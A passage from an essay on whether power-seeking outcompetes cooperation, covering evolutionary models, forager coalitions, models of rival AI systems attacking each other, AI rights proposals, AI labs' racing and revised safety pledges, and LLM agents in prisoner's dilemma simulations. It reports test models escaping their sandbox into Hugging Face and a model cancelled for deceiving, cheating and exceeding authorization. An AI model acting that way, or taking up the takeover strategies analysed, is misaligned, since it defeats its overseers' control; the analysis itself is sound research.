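Weaker players may not need an alliance if they can choose whom to deal with. *Avoiding the bullies* (Foley, Smead and colleagues, 2021) simulates players who meet over a resource and either fight for it or give way. A simple convention, such as hosts giving way to guests, prevents most fights. The paper then ranks the players and gives the higher-ranking one a reward whenever two fight. When 20 players meet at random and this reward is large, the convention collapses, and the top half always fight while the bottom half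 always give way.

When players could choose partners, the convention survived among most of them however unequal they were. Bullies still visited others, but hardly anyone visited them. In a third version, rank depended on accumulated winnings, as premise 3 requires. Popular partners grew strong, became aggressive, lost their visitors and fell in rank again. Nobody stayed on top permanently, because players kept their power only while others visited them. But each player could make only one visit per round, so the result doesn't cover a conqueror who can attack several neighbors in one summer and therefore doesn't need visitors.

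### Foragers who combine against bullies

*Conflict and the Evolution of Social Control*, by the anthropologist Boehm (2000), describes alliances within small bands of nomadic hunter-gatherers. These bands, which in prehistory probably had at least thirty members, share the meat of large game. On every continent they treat bullying as an offense. When a man tries to dominate the others, the rest of the band gossips about him, then puts pressure on him, and in the worst cases kills him.

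Boehm thinks people inherited a readiness to dominate and submit from an ancestor they share with chimpanzees, so he doesn't consider them naturally egalitarian. He thinks they also inherited a dislike of being dominated, which leads the weaker members of a group to combine. They also have a practical reason to combine, which is to protect the sharing of meat. Hunters bring home large animals only occasionally, so families share to even out their luck, and a bully who took most of the meat would ruin the arrangement.

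In such a band, a would-be ruler loses because he faces all the other adults at once. The band must stay constantly vigilant, and somebody has to risk confronting a dangerous man. Boehm means equality only among adult men, and he sets aside domination within families. He also infers what prehistoric bands were like mainly from recent ones, since there is little archaeological evidence of their politics.

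Apes sometimes form coalitions against dominant individuals, but these are usually small and short-lived, according to *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution*. Human coalitions have trouble growing beyond a certain size. A band of 30 has 435 pairs of people whose friendships and quarrels matter to the rest, and a group of 150 has 11,175. In the model in *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies*, coalitions of more than about 150 people are too hard to maintain, and the population splits into rival coalitions or goes back to chiefs. The model assumes this figure of 150, so its results aren't independent evidence for the limit. The paper also mentions larger groups that stayed egalitarian, including the Iroquois Confederation.

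Boehm observes that hierarchy often returns after foragers settle down, partly because larger groups benefit from capable leaders. A settled group may therefore give up its protection against bullies even though no bully has defeated it.

### Enough power to deter

The band can restrain a bully only because it is stronger than he is. P2P Foundation's *Reverse Dominance Hierarchy and State Formation* quotes Boehm: "the rank and file itself manages to dominate." If every enforcer has to be stronger than those it restrains, the enforcer needs power in place of the individual cooperator, and somebody must still gather that power first.

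This objection applies only partly to a coalition of the weak. The coalition is strong only while its members agree, so no member can use its strength in a private quarrel. Nor does any member have to become strong alone, so a forager who wants to cooperate needs allies more than physical strength. But the coalition as a group still controls what each member gets, and it can turn on someone who is merely unpopular.

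An enforcer also doesn't always have to be stronger. Suppose an attacker gains G if it wins and loses L if it loses. Attacking is worthwhile only if its chance of winning is greater than

$$\frac{L}{G+L}$$

If an attacker would lose three times as much from defeat as it would gain from victory, it needs a better than 75 percent chance of winning to make war worthwhile. A defender who expects to lose two wars out of three can therefore still deter the attacker. To dominate the attacker, the defender would have to win reliably and then decide what the attacker receives. Deterrence, unlike domination, can also be mutual, as it is between two states that could ruin each other.

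Deterrence fails against an attacker that doesn't care about its losses, such as one of Carlsmith's locusts, and it fails if the victim can't strike back after a surprise attack. It can also look like preparation for conquest, because an army strong enough to defend a border can often invade as well. Still, the distinction weakens the argument for seeking power first. A cooperator in a lawless world needs some power before an attack comes, but it may not need more than its rivals have. It can also acquire that power while cooperating, as the pool-punishers do.

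### One authority for everyone

Alliances and local police leave somebody outside who might still be a threat. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worried that competition among future minds would favor those that worked constantly and gave up play, art and perhaps even consciousness. No individual mind could prevent this by behaving differently, because others would replace it. Bostrom argued that under some conditions only global coordination could prevent it.

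Bostrom's remedy was a "singleton," a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence, with a great variety of people and groups beneath it. It would change which traits selection favors. Suppose two kinds of mind are equally common, and those without hobbies increase by 10 percent a year while those with hobbies increase by 6 percent. A tax that moved 2 points of growth from the first kind to the second would let both grow by 8 percent, and neither would have to change its aims.

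Such an authority could do this only if it had no outside competitor, because otherwise it would face the same pressure. That answers the objection about levels, since the authority would have no rival or superior to fear, but it would also have nobody to correct it.

Carlsmith favors a good deal of constraint on competition, but he compares the frightening side of such constraint to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that they could not overthrow him. People who propose control from above tend to picture the version they like best, and they may instead get one that is totalitarian, or one that is incompetent, like a monopoly or guild that keeps out anyone with a better idea. An authority that banned experiments to prevent dangerous ones could preserve its own mistakes indefinitely.

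He also doubts the control would work. The authority would have to foresee changes in its surroundings and conflicts among its own members, and selection would continue inside it. Officials who valued their office for its own sake might rise, as Michels described in political parties. Bostrom's proposal makes premise 6 false, but it depends heavily on premise 5.

### One powerful AI system or many

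Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, ask whether powerful AI systems that seek power would leave one survivor or many. In their basic model, the first system attacks as soon as it can, and the second prepares a defense. The attack succeeds if

$$\text{attack time} < \text{lag} + \text{defense time}$$

where the lag is how far the second system's development trails the first's. If the lag is 60 days, an attack takes 6 days to prepare and a defense takes 3, the second system has no chance. If the lag is 15 days and an attack takes 30, the defense is ready on day 18 and the attack comes too late. The time each system needs to develop before it can do either makes no difference, because it delays both equally.

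A system that can choose will also consider what happens if its attack fails. Suppose it values victory at 10, leaving its rival alone at 4 and a failed attack at 3. It will attack if it thinks its chance of winning is above 14 percent. If sanctions lowered the value of a failed attack to −20, it would attack only if it thought its chance was above 80 percent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend making failure worse for the attacker, for example by having the other systems refuse to trade with it.

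More rivals also make attacking less attractive. A system with a 90 percent chance of defeating each rival has only a 35 percent chance of defeating all ten, if the results are independent. A weakness shared by all ten would remove this protection. A system that doesn't know whether it is ahead has another reason to defend itself, since a rival may already be preparing an attack.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think people would be safer with many systems than with one. If one system in ten shares human values, a single survivor has a 10 percent chance of being that one. In a large population, about a tenth of the systems would share human values, and people could join coalitions as small states do. But the systems could go to war with each other, and people could die as bystanders. Which risk is greater depends on how often the systems would fight, which the models don't establish.

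The models also leave out bargaining. Rivals can usually do better by settling than by fighting, but the leader may be unable to commit to a settlement, because it would still gain by attacking after the laggard had made concessions. Each side may also misrepresent its strength. If the two had much to gain from trade, the leader might keep its word, and more than one system would then survive.

Many competing AI systems may be a likelier outcome than a single dominant one. Millidge (2026) argues in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, that hardware limits slow any system trying to improve itself, and that competitors are too closely matched for one to pull far ahead.

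### When weapons favor attack

Having many independent powers is less reassuring if advanced AI makes devastating weapons cheap. Suppose each group with such a weapon has a 0.1 percent chance per year of using it. The chance that at least one group does so within 50 years is 22 percent with 5 groups and 99 percent with 100. Threats of retaliation also work less well with more groups, because at least one is more likely to be reckless or suicidal. Some people conclude that one authority, or a few governments acting together, must control the technology before it spreads.

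One reply is that the balance between attack and defense can change. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite work suggesting that small investments in cybersecurity favor attackers while larger ones may favor defenders. If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random, the defender has a 1 percent chance of fixing the flaw the attacker found. If the defender finds and fixes 95, that chance rises to 95 percent. This helps with software, but it does little to protect against a weapon that nobody knows how to stop.

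Critics also worry about whoever holds the monopoly. Its supporters answer that advanced AI could create so much wealth that a few mildly generous rulers could give everyone a good life at little cost to themselves. Even if they could, everyone else would depend on the rulers staying generous and have no way to remove them. The case for concentrated control is therefore strongest for particular weapons that defenders can't stop, and much weaker for AI as a whole.

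### Legal rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose a legal alternative. (Goldstein also co-wrote the models of competing AI systems.) They consider AI systems with roughly human ability and goals that people don't share. They argue that under current law, people and these systems would each do best to disable the other permanently. In their example, peace is worth 3,000 to each side and a surprise attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker, a thousand times the payoffs in the original prisoner's dilemma table.

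A simple promise of peace wouldn't help, because either side could still gain by breaking it. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. People and AI systems could then make many small trades, with little at risk in each, and an attack would destroy the value of all future trades.

Suppose trade eventually adds 3,000 to each side's payoff. Peace is then worth 6,000, which is more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. Each side would still attack if it expected the other to, because it would get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by keeping the peace. With these numbers, each keeps the peace only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a similar game with one peaceful and one violent equilibrium. The peaceful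 one disappears if the AI system would gain at least as much by fighting.

Trade therefore has to remain valuable to the stronger side. In Colnaghi and colleagues' model of unequal partners, a strong player stops reciprocating when the weak one has too little to offer. People might end up in the weak player's position if AI systems came to do nearly all work better and more cheaply. People could still sell something, but an AI system might gain more by taking their land and power plants.

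The proposal also needs someone to enforce the contracts. In a commentary for LawAI, Salib and Goldstein compare AI systems with corporations and nation-states, which already have such rights. Corporations obey courts partly because the state is stronger. States often keep agreements without a stronger authority over them, but they also go to war. If courts could overpower an AI system, rights would give it a reason not to resist, but if the courts couldn't, peace would depend on how much the system wanted to keep trading.

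Some experts worry that giving AI systems rights would make it illegal to shut down a dangerous one. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that due process could allow a shutdown, as human rights law allows limits on people's rights. But legal permission to shut down a system is useful only if someone is still able to do it.

*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving AI systems ownership of their weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and the computers they need. It asks why a superintelligence would respect this agreement after getting what it wanted, and answers partly that AI systems would need protection from one another. They might then enforce property rights together, as foragers band together against a bully. This would keep people safe only if the AI systems treated an attack on human property as a threat to their own.

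## AI companies that race in order to make AI safe

Some people who build AI systems have defended their work with a version of the power-first argument. In May 2015, the investor Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. At the end of that year, they and others founded OpenAI.

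OpenAI's 2018 Charter makes the argument more formally. The company's mission is to make sure that everyone benefits from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that works largely on its own and outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The Charter says that to influence the outcome, OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. OpenAI expected to need substantial resources for this, and promised to use any influence it gained for everyone's benefit.

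In the Charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. A company that kept this promise would be giving up power for the sake of its aim.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company argued that the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers need such systems to study. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude adds that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

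Researchers who need advanced models to study don't have to beat a rival, since they could study the rival's models if the rival let them. The claim about who should be at the frontier does depend on beating rivals (premise 2) and on nobody else being able to restrain them (premise 6). It also depends on the company's aims surviving success (premise 5), which some of OpenAI's founders already doubted within their own small group in 2017. While the founders were arguing over who would control a for-profit version of the company, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that they wanted to avoid an AGI dictatorship, so it was a bad idea to create a structure in which he could become the dictator.

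For an AI company, cooperation means something like delaying a model, or spending computing power on precautions, when this leaves the company worse off but benefits everyone else. The question is whether companies that don't do this displace those that do.

### Few companies and few deaths

Most of the evolutionary models described earlier have many players and run for many generations. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and they seldom fail or give rise to new ones. The closest example of offspring is Anthropic, which inherited people and methods from OpenAI. But its founders left because they disagreed with OpenAI's direction, so the new company differed in the trait that matters here. One or two such events are too few for selection to have shaped how these companies behave.

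A company can still become less important without going out of business, because money, staff and computing power move toward whichever companies are doing well. The replicator equation describes this shift too, with computing power in place of offspring. Suppose two companies start with equal computing power. One doubles it every year, while the other takes fewer precautions and multiplies it by 2.5. After three years, the more careful company has 34 percent of their combined computing power, down from half.

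A single delay does much less damage. If a company that grows 2.5-fold a year stops growing for two weeks and then resumes at its old rate, it ends up about 3.5 percent smaller than it would have been, and that percentage stays the same over time. This kind of selection would therefore work mainly against precautions that slow a company's growth year after year. A short delay could matter more if customers or investors left during it and stayed away.

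Companies can copy each other faster than new ones form or old ones fail, but they copy caution as well as haste. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied safety measures to what its models could do. OpenAI published its own version that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

Selection can also happen among a company's employees. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that employees had resigned before OpenAI's leaders began to discuss slowing down. If the most worried people are the most likely to leave, those who remain will be less worried on average, even though nobody has changed their mind. At OpenAI, the departures, together with public warnings from former researchers, also seem to have led to more caution.

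Foresight probably explains more than any of this. Alchian's argument about profitable firms works even if no manager understands why the firm survived. AI executives, by contrast, often talk about what will happen if a rival gets ahead, and they change their plans accordingly. So if the power-first argument applies to AI companies, it mainly supports the conclusion that cooperators come to behave like power-seekers, because power-seekers have had little time to replace them.

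### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out how such foresight affects safety. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

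A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters. Skimping on precautions gains a team little when μ is large, but lets it overtake almost any rival when μ is small.

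Suppose first that no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/μ. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The two effects balance when

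$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this comes to more than 1, everyone takes full precautions.

With two teams, enmity of 1 and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of s = 0.5. The risk of disaster is 50 percent, and each team has a 25 percent chance of building a working AI. If both took full precautions (s = 1), there would be no disaster and each would have a 50 percent chance. But a team that secretly cut its safety to 0.8 would win the race 68 percent of the time, and its AI would work in 80 percent of those cases. Its chance of success would rise to 54 percent, and its rival's would fall to 32 percent. The rival has the same incentive, so both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where a further cut to 0.4 would lower a team's chance of success from 25 to 24 percent.

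A team that cheats gains only about 4 percentage points. Any penalty worth more than that would keep both teams at full safety, provided someone could detect the cheating and impose the penalty.

In this example, disaster becomes more likely when each team learns its own capability. A team that knows only its own capability x chooses s = x/2, so even the most capable team possible takes no more precautions than it would have without knowing x. The winner's capability averages 2/3, so the winning AI's safety averages 1/3, and the risk of disaster is 67 percent.

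When every team knows everyone's capability, only the leader's margin matters. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level of s − Δ or lower. Winning would bring the second team at most s − Δ, while letting the leader win brings it s(1 − e). The second team stops trying when these are equal, at s = Δ/e. A leader that is barely ahead therefore has to give up nearly all its precautions to stay ahead.

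Other cases follow from the same formulas:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if teams know their own | Risk if teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because only one team can win and each additional team makes losing more likely. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team rarely wins when there are many teams. In the evolutionary models, by contrast, having few competitors favors rivalry.

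The model does not assume that any team is selfish. Enmity is only a judgment about how bad a rival's success would be, and a company can hold that judgment for good reasons. But a company that trusts nobody else to build AI has high enmity, so it will accept more risk to finish first. The Charter's promise to assist a rival works in the opposite direction, because a company that sincerely regards another project's success as equal to its own has an enmity of 0 and no reason to skimp on safety. However, the promise covers only projects with the right values, and rivals in a close race may find it hard to see those values in one another.

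The model makes some important simplifications: every team has the same enmity, there is a single finish line, and safety only slows a team down. A commenter in the forum discussion *AI arms race* objected to the last of these, saying that a team may need to make its AI safe, at least in some respects, for it to be useful in the real world. If so, caution and speed conflict less than the model assumes, at least for faults that customers would notice.

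### Power-seeking in the name of safety

The wider AI safety community has also gathered influence in order to make AI safe. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, called the community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that its members tend to do things that significantly increase its power, whatever their motives. They raise a lot of money, seek positions in governments and companies, recruit students, and try to influence which values AI systems have. Ngo didn't call this selfish or necessarily mistaken, and he granted that nobody gets anything done without some of it. He thought the community did more of it than most advocacy groups because its members felt great urgency and chose their actions by working backward from the results they wanted.

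Ngo's second claim was that people resist those who gather power, whatever their reasons. Outsiders can't easily tell a sincere explanation from an excuse, since the actions may be the same either way, so they look at who ends up with more control. His examples of backlash include criticism of billionaire donors, hostile journalism about AI safety, and an "accelerationist" movement in favor of open-source AI. He said that companies trying to build AGI are also strongly power-seeking, and he thought this was a big reason for public hostility toward them.

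He also expected the struggle to get harder as more people realized that control over AI is an important kind of power, because those who are best at winning such struggles would join in. A small group that got in early because nobody else was interested might then be outmatched.

If Ngo is right, a power-first policy has greater drawbacks than it seems to, because every gain creates opponents. The foragers who combined against bullies reacted similarly. He advised doing work that others would consider legitimate, such as informing the public or preventing power from becoming too concentrated, and caring more about whether decision-makers are competent than whether they already share one's worries. In a later addition to the post, he argued against seeing it as one's job to "ensure" that things go well. People who think this way try to control others, the attempt backfires, and they respond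 by seeking more control.

Some readers thought Ngo's term covered too much. For example, someone who goes to networking events to improve housing policy is seeking influence, but hardly anyone would object. Ngo replied that going to one such event isn't power-seeking but approaching powerful people at every opportunity is, and that he was describing a pattern across a whole movement. Another reader objected that only getting the right people into power would work, but still wanted limits on how they could use that power, with those limits in place as they acquired it. Even this reader was suspicious of asking others to trust that the right people would stay in charge and know what to do later.

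A later reviewer thought Ngo's facts were right but his advice didn't matter much. The reviewer expected American politics to polarize around AI safety once enough voters cared about it, however modestly its supporters behaved. Neither Ngo nor the reviewer offers a way to measure the backlash, but it didn't stop OpenAI and Anthropic from each reaching a value of about 800 billion dollars by April 2026 (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*).

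### Races that nobody won

The case for racing also assumes that building AI first gives a lasting advantage (premise 3). Scott Alexander disputes this in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023). Edison, Benz and Ford got rich, but electricity and cars spread to every developed country without giving anyone lasting control over the others. Nuclear weapons were an exception, since a country either had them or didn't. Alexander thought AI was more like the stealth bomber, where a country that falls behind has a somewhat worse version.

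He allowed that an AI system could improve itself so quickly that a six-month lead would become insurmountable overnight. But he argued that nobody would then have time to check that the system still did what they wanted, so even the winner would probably lose control. He concluded that people can't dismiss the danger by calling AI an ordinary technology and also insist that winning is vital. He did think it would be better for someone to win if they had learned how to give AI systems the right aims and the others would not adopt the method.

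The companies' record so far mostly supports Alexander's view of leads. OpenAI was well ahead of the field when it released ChatGPT in 2022, but Anthropic, then less than two years old, has since caught up with it in value. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, expects models from around the world, including freely available ones, to come close to today's best.

However, Alexander's argument doesn't rule out an intermediate case, in which AI speeds up AI research enough for a lead to grow over months or years, but slowly enough for the leader to keep checking its work. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane writes that AI systems are not yet improving themselves without human help, but can already do some research tasks that would take a skilled person several days. If AI's help with research goes mainly to whoever has the best model, premise 3 could become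 true of AI companies, although it wasn't true of car makers.

### Promises that rivals made expensive

We would expect companies under competitive pressure to drop the promises that would disadvantage them most if rivals don't follow. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI named two arrangements meant to keep it from racing: the Charter's promise to assist another project, and a cap on investors' returns, meant to reduce the incentive to take catastrophic risks for profit. OpenAI gave up the cap when it restructured in 2025. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the company also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement.

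In April 2026, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published a new statement called *Our principles*. It contains no promise to step aside for anyone. Altman wrote instead that he expected periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". Omitting the old promise is weaker evidence than withdrawing it, but the change is the one the argument predicts. Keeping the promise would have taken OpenAI out of the race, while a joint pause would hold back its rivals as much as OpenAI.

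Desmarais quotes Altman as writing that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer is for no one to have the ring. In its principles, OpenAI accordingly favors spreading AI as widely as possible. It also defends buying huge amounts of computing power while its revenue is relatively small, as a step toward universal prosperity.

Some safety promises now depend explicitly on what rivals do. In April 2025, critics objected to a new line in OpenAI's safety rules: if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" (Fortune, 2025). This looks a little like tit-for-tat, but lowering one's own safeguards does little to punish the rival, and most of the added risk falls on people outside the race.

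Anthropic went through a similar change. Under the 2023 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company would stop training more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough. A 2024 revision allowed it to lower its requirements if a rival was about to reach the same capability without equivalent safeguards, reasoning that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to stop unilaterally. It argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world might become less safe.

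This is the clearest case in favor of the argument. Anthropic, whose founders left a rival partly over safety, found that a burdensome promise made sense only if other companies made it too, and changed the promise. No other company replaced Anthropic, and its leaders may want the same things as before. Their policy changed, as one would expect if incentives rather than selection caused the change.

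### What companies gave up in 2026

Events at OpenAI in the second half of 2026 are harder to fit into this account. In July, models the company was testing broke out of their restricted environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 7, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its upcoming Astra model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a model at that level during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

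OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold, and many other projects were waiting until engineers could move them to more secure systems. New monitoring used extra computing power equal to about 20 percent of that used by the work being monitored. The company wrote that these measures had brought "great cost and delays".

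A two-week pause is a one-time delay from which a company can recover. The monitoring continues, but if it takes a constant share of the company's computing power, it makes the company smaller without lowering its growth rate. If everything took 20 percent more computing power, a company growing 2.5-fold a year would be roughly two and a half months behind where it would otherwise be.

OpenAI then announced, on September 28, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but also more prone to doing things nobody had authorized. The same day, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to document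 their safety case before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

These decisions count against the argument, since a leading company accepted losses before its rivals had agreed to do the same. But they don't count very heavily, because the company lost only one version and about a month, and remained a leading company. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, and two more models, Sol and Luna, the week before. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

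Self-interest could also explain part of the delay. A model that deceives its makers and exceeds its instructions is a poor product, as the commenter on the race model would have predicted. OpenAI was under scrutiny after the break-in, and it announced the delay a day before AI executives were to meet President Trump. An outsider can't tell how much each of these reasons mattered. A better test would be a delay long enough for a rival to take the lead, made because of a danger that customers would never notice.

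### When governments step in

Premise 6 requires that nobody enforces rules, and by 2026 that was no longer entirely true of AI companies. In May, OpenAI published an account of how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice. In June, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreigners' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company withdrew both until July. Tech Brew reported that the government was also vetting new models before release. Altman called this "not our preferred long term model" in a memo.

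Government power doesn't necessarily protect the more cautious competitor. Desmarais reports that in February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the Trump administration unrestricted military use of its AI. The government labeled the company a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using Claude. OpenAI signed a deal with the Department of War on February 28.

Within weeks, that customer replaced a company that refused its terms with one that accepted them, which is how cooperators lose according to the argument. But the refusal also led some users to boycott ChatGPT and switch to Claude, and two months later investors valued Anthropic as highly as OpenAI. Nobody knows whether Anthropic would have been worth more if it had agreed. It clearly survived losing one powerful customer because it had many others, whereas a tribe that loses to a conqueror has nothing similar to fall back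 on.

### Asking everyone to slow down together

By September, OpenAI was asking for rules that would also bind its competitors. Siddiqui reports that Altman told employees he was open to a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies, though agreement might be difficult. Lehane called for mandatory national safety requirements and shared standards on when development should slow or stop. He announced the company's support for four California bills, including some it had previously declined to endorse.

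Such rules benefit a company that wants to be careful, because they make its rivals pay for precautions too. They may also benefit a company that wants to protect its position, if they are harder on newcomers. Lehane writes that the requirements should apply only to the few laboratories with the most capable models, and should not entrench incumbents. OpenAI's response to a rule that would cost it more than its rivals will be a test of its motives.

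On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want AI companies to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. As *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes the proposal, a company that holds back alone can fall behind, but under a common rule each company would know what its rivals had to do. The proposal doesn't yet specify the first threshold or what evidence would be enough to pass it.

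Supporters of the Charter's original reasoning could see this as a success. OpenAI reached the frontier, and governments and competitors now have to listen when it asks for restraint. A small advocacy group making the same proposal would have had less influence. But OpenAI's progress is part of why everyone else is hurrying, and the company is still competing while it waits for an answer.

To help create a common measure, OpenAI also published a record of how well its models predict text. In the race model, this kind of openness can be dangerous. With two hostile teams and skill four times as important as in the worked case, making both teams' capabilities public raises the risk of disaster from 0 to 23 percent. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements, and an agreement to take full precautions would remove the risk. Whether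 publishing the record makes AI safer therefore depends on whether the other companies respond by negotiating or by speeding up.

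## Simulated populations of language-model agents

AI companies are too few and too long-lived for selection to have shaped them much, but researchers can copy and delete AI agents thousands of times in a day. Since 2024, several groups have tested large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, in repeated dilemmas where the agents that score best multiply. Each agent is a language model with written instructions, called a prompt. Selection changes how common each prompt and model is, but it does not alter the models.

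### Models that write whole strategies

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy was to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral, and GPT-4o turned the strategies into computer code. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

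Twelve players then went through a Moran process in which each player's fitness was its total score against all the others. Players passed on only their attitude, and before each match a player drew one of the 25 strategies the model had written for that attitude.

When the population started with four players of each attitude, aggressive players took over in 4 to 19 percent of runs, depending on the model and the prompt. Luck alone would have given them 33 percent. With GPT-4o and the simplest prompt, the average points per round were these:

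| | Against aggressive players | Against cooperative players |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive player's score | 1.81 | 2.09 |
| Cooperative player's score | 1.55 | 3.00 |

The aggressive player beats the cooperative one by 2.09 to 1.55, but two cooperative players get 3.00 each. In a large population of only these two types, cooperative players score higher on average once they make up more than 22 percent of the population. As with tit-for-tat, this pattern is more evidence against premise 2, that success means beating rivals.

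Below 22 percent, aggression is the better strategy, because an aggressive player does best against other aggressive players. When eight of the twelve players started out aggressive, aggression took over in 66 percent of runs with this model and prompt, almost exactly the rate expected by chance.

### Whether better reasoning helps aggressors

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models from three companies and ran each contest 500 times. From an equal start, aggressive players took over in 2 to 27 percent of runs. Cooperative players won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, and neutral players did in the other two.

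One of the prompts asked the model to criticize its own strategy and then rewrite it. This extra reasoning helped the aggressive strategies more than the cooperative ones:

| Model | Aggressive score as a share of cooperative score, first draft | The same after rewriting | Aggressive takeovers, first draft | The same after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 91% | 2% | 23% |
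| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51% | 82% | 2% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% | 93% | 14% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 45% | 58% | 2% | 4% |

Some of the aggressive strategies improved by becoming less aggressive. Claude Sonnet 4.6's cooperative strategies cooperated 56 percentage points more often than its aggressive ones before rewriting, but only 16 points more often afterward. The rewritten aggressive strategies still scored less than the cooperative ones against every type of opponent. But the difference in scores was now so small that, in a population of twelve, much of the outcome depends on luck.

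Newer models did not consistently write better aggressive strategies. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive first drafts defected almost all the time and averaged about 1.06 points a round, compared with about 2.05 for GPT-4o's. Each of the newer models wrote the code for its own strategies, so differences between companies may partly reflect programming ability.

Mistakes helped aggressors more reliably than reasoning did. When each move had a 10 percent chance of coming out wrong, aggressive takeovers from an equal start became more common in all twelve combinations, rising to between 14 and 40 percent. Willis and colleagues found a similar effect with the older models. They suggest that mild aggression is more likely to go unpunished when players can't be sure a defection was intentional.

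### Tournaments with a shorter future

The models in both of those experiments wrote their strategies in advance. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) instead had models choose and explain each move, producing almost 32,000 decisions. They told each model the chance that the match would end after any given round and instructed it to maximize its total score.

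Their main tournaments had 24 players, two each of Gemini, an OpenAI model and ten standard strategies such as tit-for-tat. After each of the first four phases, they multiplied each type's numbers by the square of its score per move relative to the average type, and rounded the result. A type that scored 20 percent above average would thus get 44 percent more copies before rounding. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini:

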